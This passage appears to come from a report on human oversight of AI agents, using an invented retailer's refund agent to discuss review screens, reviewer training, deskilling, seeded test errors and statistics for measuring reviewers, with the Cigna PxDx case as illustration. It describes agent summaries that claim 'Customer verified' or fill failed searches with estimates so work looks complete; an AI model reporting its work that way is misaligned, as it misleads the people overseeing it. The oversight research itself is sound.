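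An AI system can also respond to the user's reasoning instead of presenting a recommendation. In *AI Help Me Think but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in an investment task. The system that built on people's reasoning led to slightly better outcomes, but the one that gave recommendations took less effort and offered more new ideas.

### Design choices and their price

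Very little of this research measured how well reviewers of agents catch errors, so most recommendations for an agent's screen combine a tested idea with an inference:

| Design choice | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Put records from source systems beside the agent's account | Reading time, and connections to each system | More context tested with agents; this layout inferred |
| Base check marks on those records, not on the agent's report | Fewer finished-looking items | Inferred |
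| Show assumptions and searches that found nothing | A longer screen, and false comfort if the list is incomplete | Tested only as part of larger designs |
| Offer choices besides yes and no | More for the reviewer to learn and decide | Requested by users, but untested |
| Ask for the reviewer's own answer first, for costly actions only | Time, annoyance and more false alarms | Tested on meal photographs; use with agents inferred |

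#### Evidence the agent did not choose

The best evidence for showing reviewers more than the agent's request is Hossain and colleagues' experiment, in which people with more context refused more unsafe requests but took longer. The experiment did not test whether reviewers do better with independent records than with the agent's own account, so the argument for independent records relies on examples such as the pizza order, where the cart would have revealed the error.

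Taking a record from a source system does not make it independent if the agent chose which record to show. Order 48213 is a real order, and the database will confirm everything about it, but the agent selected it. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' research saw the same limit in the agent's citations: "We can only validate by the path they go through". The retailer's software should therefore run a few fixed searches of its own for every refund, whatever the agent did. For the Novak refund, the screen could then show:

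| Agent's account | What the software found |
|---|---|
| "Customer verified" | The sender's address is not on Marta Nowak's account |
| Order 48213 | The sender's address is on guest order 48377 |
| "Damage confirmed" | The photograph shows a torn sleeve; both orders contain this jacket |

The second row takes a few seconds to read and is almost enough to decide the case. Software could mark "sender's address matches the order" as true or false after comparing the two, but it should not put a check mark beside "customer verified" just because the agent wrote those words. The fixed searches have to target the agent's known failures, so they will miss kinds of error nobody has thought of.

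#### Guesses and failed searches

In the aquarium task, the best clue to the error was the agent's failed search for a youth price, but the agent filled the gap with an estimate, so the answer looked complete. The screen could show "Youth price: not found. Estimated by the agent." Participants who saw lists of assumptions valued them, and two used them to find errors. Some also wanted the screen to distinguish requirements that the evidence contradicts from those for which the agent found no evidence.

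However, a list that the agent writes can omit an important assumption. Two participants worried that a short or empty list was incomplete, but less suspicious reviewers might take its shortness as a good sign. The researchers wrote these lists by hand, so software that generates them could do worse. Failed searches are safer to include because software can copy them directly from the log. Assumptions should be listed in order of importance, as one participant suggested, because a reviewer who is short of time will read only the first few.

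#### More than yes and no

Four participants in the study of the ordinary trace wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. Mitchell and colleagues also propose letting people choose between several actions before a consequential step. For the Novak refund, the reviewer could choose to refund the guest order, ask the customer, pass the case to the returns manager or stop the agent.

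Alternatives could also improve the check by giving the reviewer something to compare with the agent's choice. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises cognitive forcing because the explanations still cover only the machine's recommendation. Fok and Weld illustrate the point with a maze that has three exits. The path to one exit does little to prove that it is the nearest, but the shortest paths to all three would settle the question. They offer this as a prediction and did not test it.

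*Criticality* describes a system that labels the evidence for each claim as supporting, neutral or contradictory. In a study of 13 people, participants gave better reasons for their decisions with it than with a chatbot, but this does not show that they caught more errors. A list of alternatives can mislead by leaving out the right one, so the screen should always let the reviewer say that none fits.

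#### Delay only where it pays

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" At the retailer, the screen could show the customer's message and the possible orders, then reveal the agent's choice only after the reviewer has picked one. Unlike a countdown, which only makes reviewers wait, this gives them a task that depends on the evidence.

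Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related actions into a single review that shows everything the agent would change, if the agent can prepare the actions without carrying them out. They have not tested their suggestions on reviewers of agents, and they warn that no screen can make up for the fatigue of long sessions.

The forced step has to be rare, or reviewers will spend most of their day on it. If picking the order takes 30 seconds, doing so for all 1,000 daily refunds would take more than eight hours. The retailer could require it only for the 50 refunds a day in which the customer gives no order number and the name has no exact match. That would take 25 minutes and cover 10 of the day's 20 errors.

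## How to train reviewers

A good screen shows reviewers the deciding evidence, but they still have to recognise it. Training can help, and the best-supported method is to let people experience a machine's failures before they start live work. Warnings alone help much less. The trials of general AI courses described below cannot show whether such courses help.

Training should raise the hit rate without merely making people reject more. The refund reviewer from the earlier example stops 70% of wrong refunds and 5% of correct ones. Suppose a course raises the hit rate to 80%. This could come about in two ways:

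| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong refunds stopped a day | Correct refunds delayed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 70% | 5% | 14 of 20 | 49 of 980 |
| After a course that only adds suspicion | 80% | 9% | 16 of 20 | 90 of 980 |
| After a course that teaches better checks | 80% | 5% | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 |

The false-alarm rate of 9% is based on the assumption that the reviewer's sensitivity has not changed. An employer who measured only the hit rate would think the two courses were equally good. None of the training experiments below reports both rates, so each leaves some doubt about what people learned.

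### Warnings and experience

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment at the Berlin Institute of Technology in which engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft with the help of an automated aid. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm and proposed a diagnosis. The students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. During training, it missed two of ten faults for one group and worked perfectly for the other.

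In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups overlooked it at similar rates, 22% and 18%. The warned group had apparently learned from the first miss in the test what the other group had learned in training. If a refund reviewer learns this on the job, a customer may bear the consequences of the mistake.

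The experience helped the students only against the kind of failure they had met. At the end of the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the 23 students in the analysis accepted it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite arrangement. False diagnoses in training led people to check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to watch the system more closely while the aid reported no problem.

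In a larger experiment from 2010, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*) directly tested the effect of experiencing false diagnoses. They warned all 88 participants to check the aid's diagnoses, and half then received a false one at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave everyone a false one. Nine of the 44 people who had only been warned accepted it (20%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had also received the earlier false diagnosis (5%).

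These numbers are small. Neither experiment's reported results include how often people rejected a correct diagnosis, so greater suspicion of all diagnoses might explain part of the benefit. However, Reichenbach and colleagues found that, in the longer sessions, people who had met an early failure looked at 97% of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and both groups took about the same time. The extra information should help people accept correct diagnoses as well as reject false ones.

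*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the older research, is more pessimistic, concluding that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. It is right that training does not eliminate the bias, since two people still accepted the false diagnosis after encountering one earlier. But the fall from 20% to 5% suggests that training can reduce it.

Warnings may also fail because people often know they are being careless. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One admitted knowingly accepting output without evaluating it and blamed a lack of discipline. Another became more careful after an AI system cited an article that did not exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

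### Tutorials about the task and the machine

A tutorial can teach people more than a warning can, and they don't have to see the machine fail first. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested tutorials with 480 online participants, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. Five groups first studied patterns from a computer model that was right about 86% of the time. Some groups received rules, such as that invented reviews contain more superlatives. Others practised on ten examples with the telltale words highlighted, and one group did both. A sixth group had no tutorial.

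The five groups that had a tutorial each judged about 60% of new reviews correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Each did slightly better than the group without a tutorial, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. Examples that an algorithm chose for their coverage worked no better than random ones. Half the reviews in the collection were fake, so people could not have improved just by calling more of them fake, and the small gain probably reflects better judgement.

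Participants rated the tutorials more highly than the results justified. About 74% called theirs useful. In the group given both rules and examples, 90% did, though that group was no more accurate than the other trained groups. An employer who judges a course by its feedback forms could overrate it in the same way.

In a smaller study by Lai and colleagues, 16 students talked through their decisions. Several had memorised words such as "Chicago" as signs of a fake review without understanding why. People who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. Students who had received rules also wanted to see them while working. A refund course should therefore explain why each failure happens, and reviewers should be able to see the list of failures while they work.

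Those tutorials taught people how to do the task. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, instead taught people when to rely on an AI system. Their software searched for types of case in which people trusted the AI too much or too little. In each lesson, the participant answered one example and learned whether they and the AI had been right. The lesson then described the wider type of case, advised whether to use the AI's answer in such cases and showed more examples. At the end, participants repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

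The researchers tested this on two tasks, with about 50 people per group in the first:

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together, without lessons | Together, after lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding traffic lights in blurred photographs | 78.5% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| Answering multiple-choice questions | 52.8% | 72.9% | 75.0% | 74.4% |

In the traffic-light task, even people who had no lessons had seen a card showing the AI's accuracy for different kinds of image, such as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights. The lessons therefore added something beyond the figures. This gives a retailer reason to build practice exercises around its system sheet instead of just handing it out.

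However, this gain may have come mainly from accepting more of the AI's correct answers, rather than from catching more of its errors. After the lessons, people used the AI's answer in 25.5% of cases, up from 16.5%. A refund reviewer who improved in this way would reject fewer correct decisions but might not catch any more wrong ones. A simpler set of lessons, which gave feedback on examples but did not describe the wider type of case, produced 80.4% accuracy. That is too close to the other results to show how much the descriptions contributed.

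Mozannar and colleagues suggest that lessons made no difference to the multiple-choice questions because the AI's explanations often revealed its uncertainty, but they did not test this. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people had to work out the AI's weak spots for themselves. Only half described them correctly, and that half performed better than the rest. It seems wasteful to make reviewers guess at failures the organisation already knows about.

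### General AI-literacy courses

The AI Act's literacy duty covers the refund reviewer, but a randomised trial from 2025 suggests that a general course on AI would not be enough training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan took part. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

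Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor belonged to then scored the reasoning:

| | Correct advice in all six cases | Errors in three of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
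| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14 points. The scores cover all six cases, but only three contained flawed advice, so the drop was probably larger in those three. If the flawed advice lowered scores only there, the drop in those cases would be about 28 points. Participants didn't have to read or follow the advice, though about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

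The trial shows that wrong advice could still mislead these doctors after 20 hours of AI literacy training. They might have done worse without the course, but the trial couldn't test this because every doctor had taken it. The same limitation applies to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which compared access to a language model with conventional resources among 60 trained doctors. To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to assign some doctors to it at random and give both groups the same flawed advice.

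A general course can teach reviewers that some AI recommendations are wrong, but not which ones, so a warning at the moment of decision may help further. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

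### A course in six steps

A course for reviewers could combine the more promising methods. The order below is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested a complete course:

| Step | What the trainee does | Ready to move on when the trainee can |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The underlying work | Handles refunds without the agent | Decide ordinary refunds correctly alone |
| 2. The agent's permissions and failures | Studies the system sheet and the logs of real errors | Explain what the agent can do and where it goes wrong |
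| 3. Choosing a check | Names a check before opening any records | Predict what it would show with and without the suspected error |
| 4. Interpreting the result | Writes down what the check showed | Say whether the refund is right, wrong or still unclear |
| 5. Mixed practice | Decides right and wrong cases, with feedback after each | Catch errors without stopping many correct refunds |
| 6. Pass mark | Decides new cases without feedback | Reach a minimum hit rate and stay below a maximum false-alarm rate |

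Competence at the task comes first because people who cannot do a task have little basis for overruling a machine that can. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, who used an AI system for skin conditions. A persuasive explanation made members of the public trust the system more, whether or not the system was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training. Doctors differ from the public in other ways too, so training may not account for the whole difference.

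In the second step, the trainee should see an example of every known kind of failure. The spacecraft experiments suggest that a reviewer who has practised spotting wrong customers will not automatically spot wrong amounts. Each example should include the cause of the failure, so that the trainee can recognise the same failure in a case that looks different.

Choosing a check and interpreting its result need separate practice because people fail at each. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, 11 people accepted the final false diagnosis. Six had not looked at everything they needed to. The other five had, but four of them seemed not to have taken it in. Looking at more information would not have helped those four, but it might have helped them to write down the value they found and what they had expected to find.

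For mixed practice, the retailer could prepare three pairs of cases for each of the seven kinds of failure in its decision guide. In each pair, one refund is wrong and the other looks similar but is correct. At three minutes a case, these 42 cases take about two hours. Trainees should get feedback after each decision, including the evidence that settles it, and repeat the cases they got wrong. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a 2026 pilot in medicine, used a similar format that combined a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with a practical exercise using a chatbot.

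Half of the practice cases contain an error, compared with 2% of real refunds. Trainees need to know this, or they may be too suspicious when they review real refunds. A final block of 60 refunds with only three errors would be closer to the real job, but it would take another three hours.

The final step of training can be a test, as it was in a study by Reichenbach and colleagues. Their participants practised for about four hours without the automated aid, and the next day had to pass a 45-minute skills test before they could take part in the experiment. Reviewers should likewise be tested after they have practised with the agent, on cases they have not seen. The number of cases needed is a statistical question for the section on testing. People who fail can practise further, but they should not approve live refunds until they pass.

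### An exercise with two refunds

Trainers can use the following invented pair of cases for steps three to five. On 3 March, Leah Brandt and Omar Haddad each complained that a coat had arrived with a torn lining and asked for a refund. Shop staff then arranged replacements by phone. A week later, the refund agent reached the original complaints and proposed refunding each customer 140 euros. It wrote the same summary for both: "Damage confirmed. No earlier refund. Within policy."

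Every statement in the summaries is true. The trainer therefore asks what could make a refund wrong even so, and the trainee has to answer before opening any records. One possibility is that the customer has already accepted something else. The trainee then names a check that would reveal this and predicts its result. Only after that does the trainee look at the evidence:

| Check | Leah Brandt | Omar Haddad |
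|---|---|---|
| Compare the photograph with the order | Same coat, torn lining | Same coat, torn lining |
| Recalculate the refund | 140 euros | 140 euros |
| Search payments for an earlier refund | None | None |
| Search deliveries for a replacement | Sent on 5 March | Sent on 5 March |
| Read later messages from the customer | "The new coat is perfect, thank you." | "The new one is torn too. I'd rather have my money back." |
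| Correct decision | Reject | Approve |

The first two checks are sensible but generic, and they miss the error. Searching for an earlier refund also misses it, though this check seems more relevant because it concerns compensation. A replacement is not a payment, so the search finds nothing even if the customer has received a replacement.

A trainee who searches the deliveries will find the replacement, and could easily stop there and reject both refunds. That would catch the error in Brandt's case but create a false alarm in Haddad's. The customers' later messages show whether each refund is due. Without those messages, the right decision would be to ask the customer.

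The two refund cases let the trainer check what a trainee has learned. A trainee who only repeats the agent's checks will approve both refunds, and one who has merely become suspicious will reject both, so each will get one right. Only a trainee who finds the messages and reads them correctly has good reason to decide the cases differently. A trainee could also guess both answers correctly, so the trainer should ask for the reason.

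The agent had not read the later messages in either case, so its proposal for Haddad was right by luck. A reviewer should still approve it, and report the unread messages so that somebody can correct the agent.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers can lose the skills they learned in training, especially the ability to do the work without the agent. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees, who generated all their code with AI, felt that their programming skills were "getting rusty". Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue, and adopt processes that preserve these skills.

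The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648).

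The study was observational, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the drop. Critics pointed to workload, because the total number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The study also covered only 19 doctors, all experienced. Even if AI caused the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have become used to the system's prompts and searched less carefully without them, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

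Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer. Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested which flying skills fade by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

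If refund work is similar, a reviewer who has relied on the agent for a year will still know how to enter a refund, but will be weaker at working out which order a customer's vague message refers to. Practice without the agent should therefore concentrate on this kind of judgement.

### Refresher practice

Live work gives reviewers plenty of practice with common failures, provided that they learn which decisions were wrong. It gives them almost none with rare ones. The retailer handles about 20,000 refunds a month, so its two reviewers will together meet a failure that affects one refund in 20,000 about once a month. Refreshers should supply the cases that the job does not:

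| Practice | Suggested amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decide refunds from the customer's message alone, without the agent's answer | 10 a week, about 30 minutes | Inferred from aviation and colonoscopy |
| Work through pairs of cases with rare failures | 12 cases a month, about 36 minutes | Benefit of experiencing failures tested in simulators; the interval is a guess |
| Practise the new failures of a changed agent | Before live work with the new version | Inferred from how specific the benefit of experience was |

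If the retailer has reviewers pick the order before they see the agent's choice, as suggested for the 50 hardest refunds a day, those reviewers get part of the first kind of practice during normal work. The ten weekly refunds should then focus on other judgements, such as whether the policy covers the damage.

The evidence does not show how often to repeat this training. In Reichenbach and colleagues' longer sessions, people who had met an early failure checked more thoroughly throughout all four half-hour blocks. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure, then gradually recovered as the aid kept being right. The researchers suggest that a person who checks less and suffers no harm has a reason to check even less. This supports repeating the experience of failure, but a two-hour session cannot show whether the effect of a failure lasts a week or a year.

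The retailer can use its own results to decide how often to hold refreshers. It could start each monthly session by testing reviewers on cases they haven't seen, then compare their hit and false-alarm rates with those from the end of the previous session. Twelve cases per person are too few to judge an individual, so the retailer should combine the results over several months. If performance keeps dropping between sessions, they need to be closer together, but if it holds steady, the retailer can try a longer gap.

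## How to test whether review works

Monthly exercises show what reviewers can do in training, but an employer also needs to know what they catch in live work. Most employers already record approval rates and decision times, which can reveal that nobody is really reviewing but can't confirm that review works. To test that, an employer has to place known errors among the real cases and have a second person recheck some of the approvals.

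### Approval rates

The refund reviewer from the first example approves 937 of 1,000 refunds a day. Several very different reviewers would have a similar approval rate:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong refunds stopped a day |
|---|---|---|
| The competent reviewer | 93.7% | 14 of 20 |
| Someone who rejects 63 refunds at random | 93.7% | about 1 of 20 |
| A perfect reviewer | 98% | 20 of 20 |
| Someone who approves everything | 100% | 0 of 20 |

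A reviewer's approval rate is informative only when it is extreme. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a batch of 200 has about a 98% chance of including at least one error, so a reviewer who approves 200 in a row has probably missed an error. A sudden change in the rate is also worth investigating, although the agent, the customers or the reviewer could have caused it.

### Decision times and the Cigna case

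A very short decision time can show that nobody looked at the evidence. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The process, called PxDx, checked whether Cigna considered the treatment necessary for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, former employees said, doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

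Cigna disputes this account. In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, it describes PxDx as simple code matching, without algorithms or AI, that it applies after treatment to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, and that 94% of claims in the process are approved and paid automatically. But software approves that 94%, so the figure doesn't show how carefully doctors checked the other 6%. The simplicity of the process is also a weak defence, because although a doctor can quickly see whether two codes match, the software has already checked that.

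Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue. Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by using PxDx. The court held that an algorithm's decision does not become a medical director's just because the director "pushes the button". It added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

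The court had to assume for this ruling that the allegations were true. Such a ruling doesn't decide who is right, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The court also dismissed the PxDx-related claims of three of the six patients because Cigna's evidence showed that their bills had not gone through PxDx. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the patients' claims broke federal benefits law. On 30 October 2026, the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

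A long decision time is much weaker evidence of careful review than a short one is of careless review. One of the AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another said that even a long exchange with an AI system could be mindless if it consisted mostly of replies like "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Conversely, someone who touches neither mouse nor keyboard may be reading carefully.

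Decision times become even less useful once managers set targets for them. A later ProPublica story, reposted by the US doctors' organisation PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. One person in the story recalled medical directors complaining that they couldn't do the job well in that time. Reviewers could get around a minimum time by leaving a refund open for 30 seconds and then approving it unread. The retailer could instead privately work out how long the quickest adequate check takes and look into faster approvals.

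### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known wrong case that an organisation places among real ones to see whether reviewers stop it. Airports have long used this method because real bombs are too rare to use for measuring anyone's hit rate. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the security officer (screener) finds it, and gives feedback. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they resume screening. The added threats also counteract the tendency to miss rare targets.

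Anthropic's test of approval prompts in Claude Code applied the same idea to an agent, but each tester got only one seed, so the test could not assess individual reviewers.

#### Realistic seeds

Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from their own airport. The screeners found 34% of the images unrealistic, either because the software had placed the threat badly or because no terrorist would hide a threat that way, for example by laying a gun on top of a small purse. They found 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the planted threats on average, but they would probably catch fewer real ones, because an unrealistic threat should be easier to spot. The rate is still useful for comparing screeners, since those who find more planted threats also do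 better in a certification test.

A refund seed can look artificial in similar ways. If someone takes a correct refund and changes only the order number, the search log and the agent's explanation may contradict it in ways they would not for a real error. It is safer to copy the complete record of a real error, then change the names and amounts consistently. Before the retailer uses the seeds, a colleague who did not make them should try to pick them out from real refunds.

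Software is a poor substitute for a colleague in checking that test material doesn't give away its own answers. In *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026), three reworded clues, including a reference in a change log to a "superseded parameter table", each passed all 64 automated checks.

#### Hard seeds as well as easy ones

The retailer should take seeds from the errors that customers reported or somebody found later, as well as from the file of errors that reviewers have already stopped, because that file contains only errors that people can catch.

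A test of review should also avoid reusing cases from the training course. In an experiment reported in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), screeners found 79% of the prohibited items they knew from training but only 58% of new ones. A test that used only familiar items would have overstated the hit rate for new ones by 21 percentage points.

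Seeding new versions of known errors can show that reviewers still catch the kinds of error the retailer knows about, but not how they would deal with a new kind. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* describes a similar limit. It reconstructed 16 faults from its software's history. The current checks stop all 16, but three got through until someone wrote checks specifically for them. The paper therefore treats the result as evidence that old faults have not returned, rather than as a measure of how well the checks detect faults in general.

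The mix of seeded errors also matters. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong amounts and 50% of wrong customers. If the seeds contain equal numbers of each, the measured hit rate is 70%. If four out of five real errors concern the wrong customer, the true rate is 58%. The retailer should either seed errors in their real proportions or calculate a rate for each kind and weight it by that kind's share of real errors.

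#### Keeping seeds from taking effect

A seeded refund must never reach a customer. The retailer could give each one a mark and set the payment and email systems to block anything with that mark. Neither the reviewer nor the agent should be able to see or change it. As a second safeguard, each seeded refund should use an invented customer whose account cannot receive money.

Someone should test the arrangement by approving a few seeds on purpose. After deciding on a seed, the reviewer needs to learn that it was one, so that nobody tries to contact an invented customer. The retailer should also keep seeds out of its accounts and any data it uses to train the agent.

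#### Telling the reviewers

Reviewers should know that some cases are seeded, roughly how often they appear and what the results are for, but not which cases they are. Secret tests can damage trust and, in some countries, may break employment or data protection law. Telling reviewers about the seeding could make them more careful, which is welcome if the seeding is permanent. If the retailer announces a single test week, reviewers may be more careful that week than usual, and the results may not reflect their normal work.

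The seeded errors must also be rare, because reviewers might catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. Adding two a day would raise the refund error rate only from 2% to 2.2%, but adding 40 in one day would raise it to 5.8%.

### How many seeds are enough

At two seeds a day, the retailer collects 40 in about a month of working days. If the reviewers stop 28, the measured hit rate is 70%, but chance alone could make it considerably higher or lower than the true rate. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for a proportion, is

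(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the measured share, *n* is the number of seeds and *z* is 1.96. More seeds narrow the range, but slowly:

| Seeds caught | Measured hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 28 of 40 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 280 of 400 | 70% | 65% to 74% |

Comparing two reviewers, or an old screen with a new one, takes even more seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number in each group is

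*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two hit rates and *p̄* is their average. Telling 70% from 50% takes about 93 seeds in each group, and telling 70% from 60% takes about 356. With one seed per reviewer per day, even the first comparison needs more than four months.

A monthly ranking of the retailer's two reviewers would be mostly noise. If both truly catch 70% of seeds and each receives 20 a month, their scores will differ by three or more catches in about four months out of ten. It would be unfair to base a bonus or a warning on that difference.

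These formulas assume that each seed is a separate piece of evidence. The retailer would learn much less from 40 copies of the same wrong-customer error than from 40 different errors, because a reviewer who knows how to spot that error will catch nearly all the copies.

### Better judgement or just more rejections

Seeds measure only the hit rate, and a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. The retailer can get the false-alarm rate from ordinary work. It investigates the 63 rejected refunds and finds that 49 were correct. It doesn't know exactly how many of the 1,000 refunds were correct, but this hardly matters if errors are rare. If it assumes that all 937 approved refunds were correct, the false-alarm rate is 49 of 986, or about 5%.

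The sensitivity measure introduced earlier, *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), combines the two rates. For the refund reviewer, *z* is 0.52 for 70% and −1.64 for 5%, so *d′* is about 2.2:

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 70% | 5% | 2.2 |
| After becoming stricter | 80% | 9% | 2.2 |
| After learning a better check | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Rejecting at random | 6.3% | 6.3% | 0 |

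The second and third rows match the two training courses compared earlier. Both have the same hit rate, but *d′* rises only for the reviewer who learned a better check.

The calculated sensitivity becomes infinite if a reviewer catches every seed or raises no false alarms. A common remedy is to add half a case to the hits or false alarms and one case to the total, so that 20 of 20 becomes 20.5 of 21. Uncertainty in the hit rate also makes the sensitivity estimate uncertain. With 28 of 40 seeds caught, the refund reviewer's true sensitivity could plausibly be from 1.8 to 2.6.

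Sterchi and colleagues found a deeper problem with *d′* when they asked screeners to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 of 31 screeners who became noticeably stricter, the hit rate for familiar items rose from 79% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 9% to 25%. Their *d′* fell from 2.25 to 2.01, which would normally suggest that they had become worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. Sterchi and colleagues think the likely explanation is that some prohibited items are much harder to recognise than others, whereas *d′* is based on the assumption that dangerous bags vary no more than harmless ones.

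They also recommend calculating a second measure, *d*ₐ = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(hit rate) − *s* × *z*(false-alarm rate)], where *s* is the spread of the evidence for harmless bags divided by its spread for dangerous ones. With *s* at 0.6, the screeners' result barely changed, from 2.03 to 2.08.

The retailer's estimate of how many refunds more caution would delay depends on the measure it uses. Under the standard assumption, the earlier calculation gave a false-alarm rate of almost 19%, or about 180 delayed refunds a day, at a hit rate of 90%. If refund errors vary in difficulty as much as hidden weapons do, the false-alarm rate at the same hit rate would be about 35%, or 340 delayed refunds a day. Sterchi and colleagues warn against assuming that their value of *s* applies to every task, so the retailer should try a stricter rule on a small share of refunds first.

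### A blind second review

Seeded test cases contain only errors that somebody thought of. Complaints reveal others, but not reliably. In 2023, according to ProPublica, a congressional committee chair wrote that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for older Americans) appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. If all the appeals were decided correctly, between about 16% and 96% of all the refusals were wrong. The range is so wide because nobody re-examined the refusals that patients didn't appeal.

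A better method is to have a second person decide some of the same refunds without knowing what the first decided. The sample should include rejections as well as approvals, or the second reviewer would know that a colleague had approved every case. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the agent's explanation. Because the second reviewer may be wrong, a third person should settle any disagreement, with new evidence where possible, such as a call to the customer.

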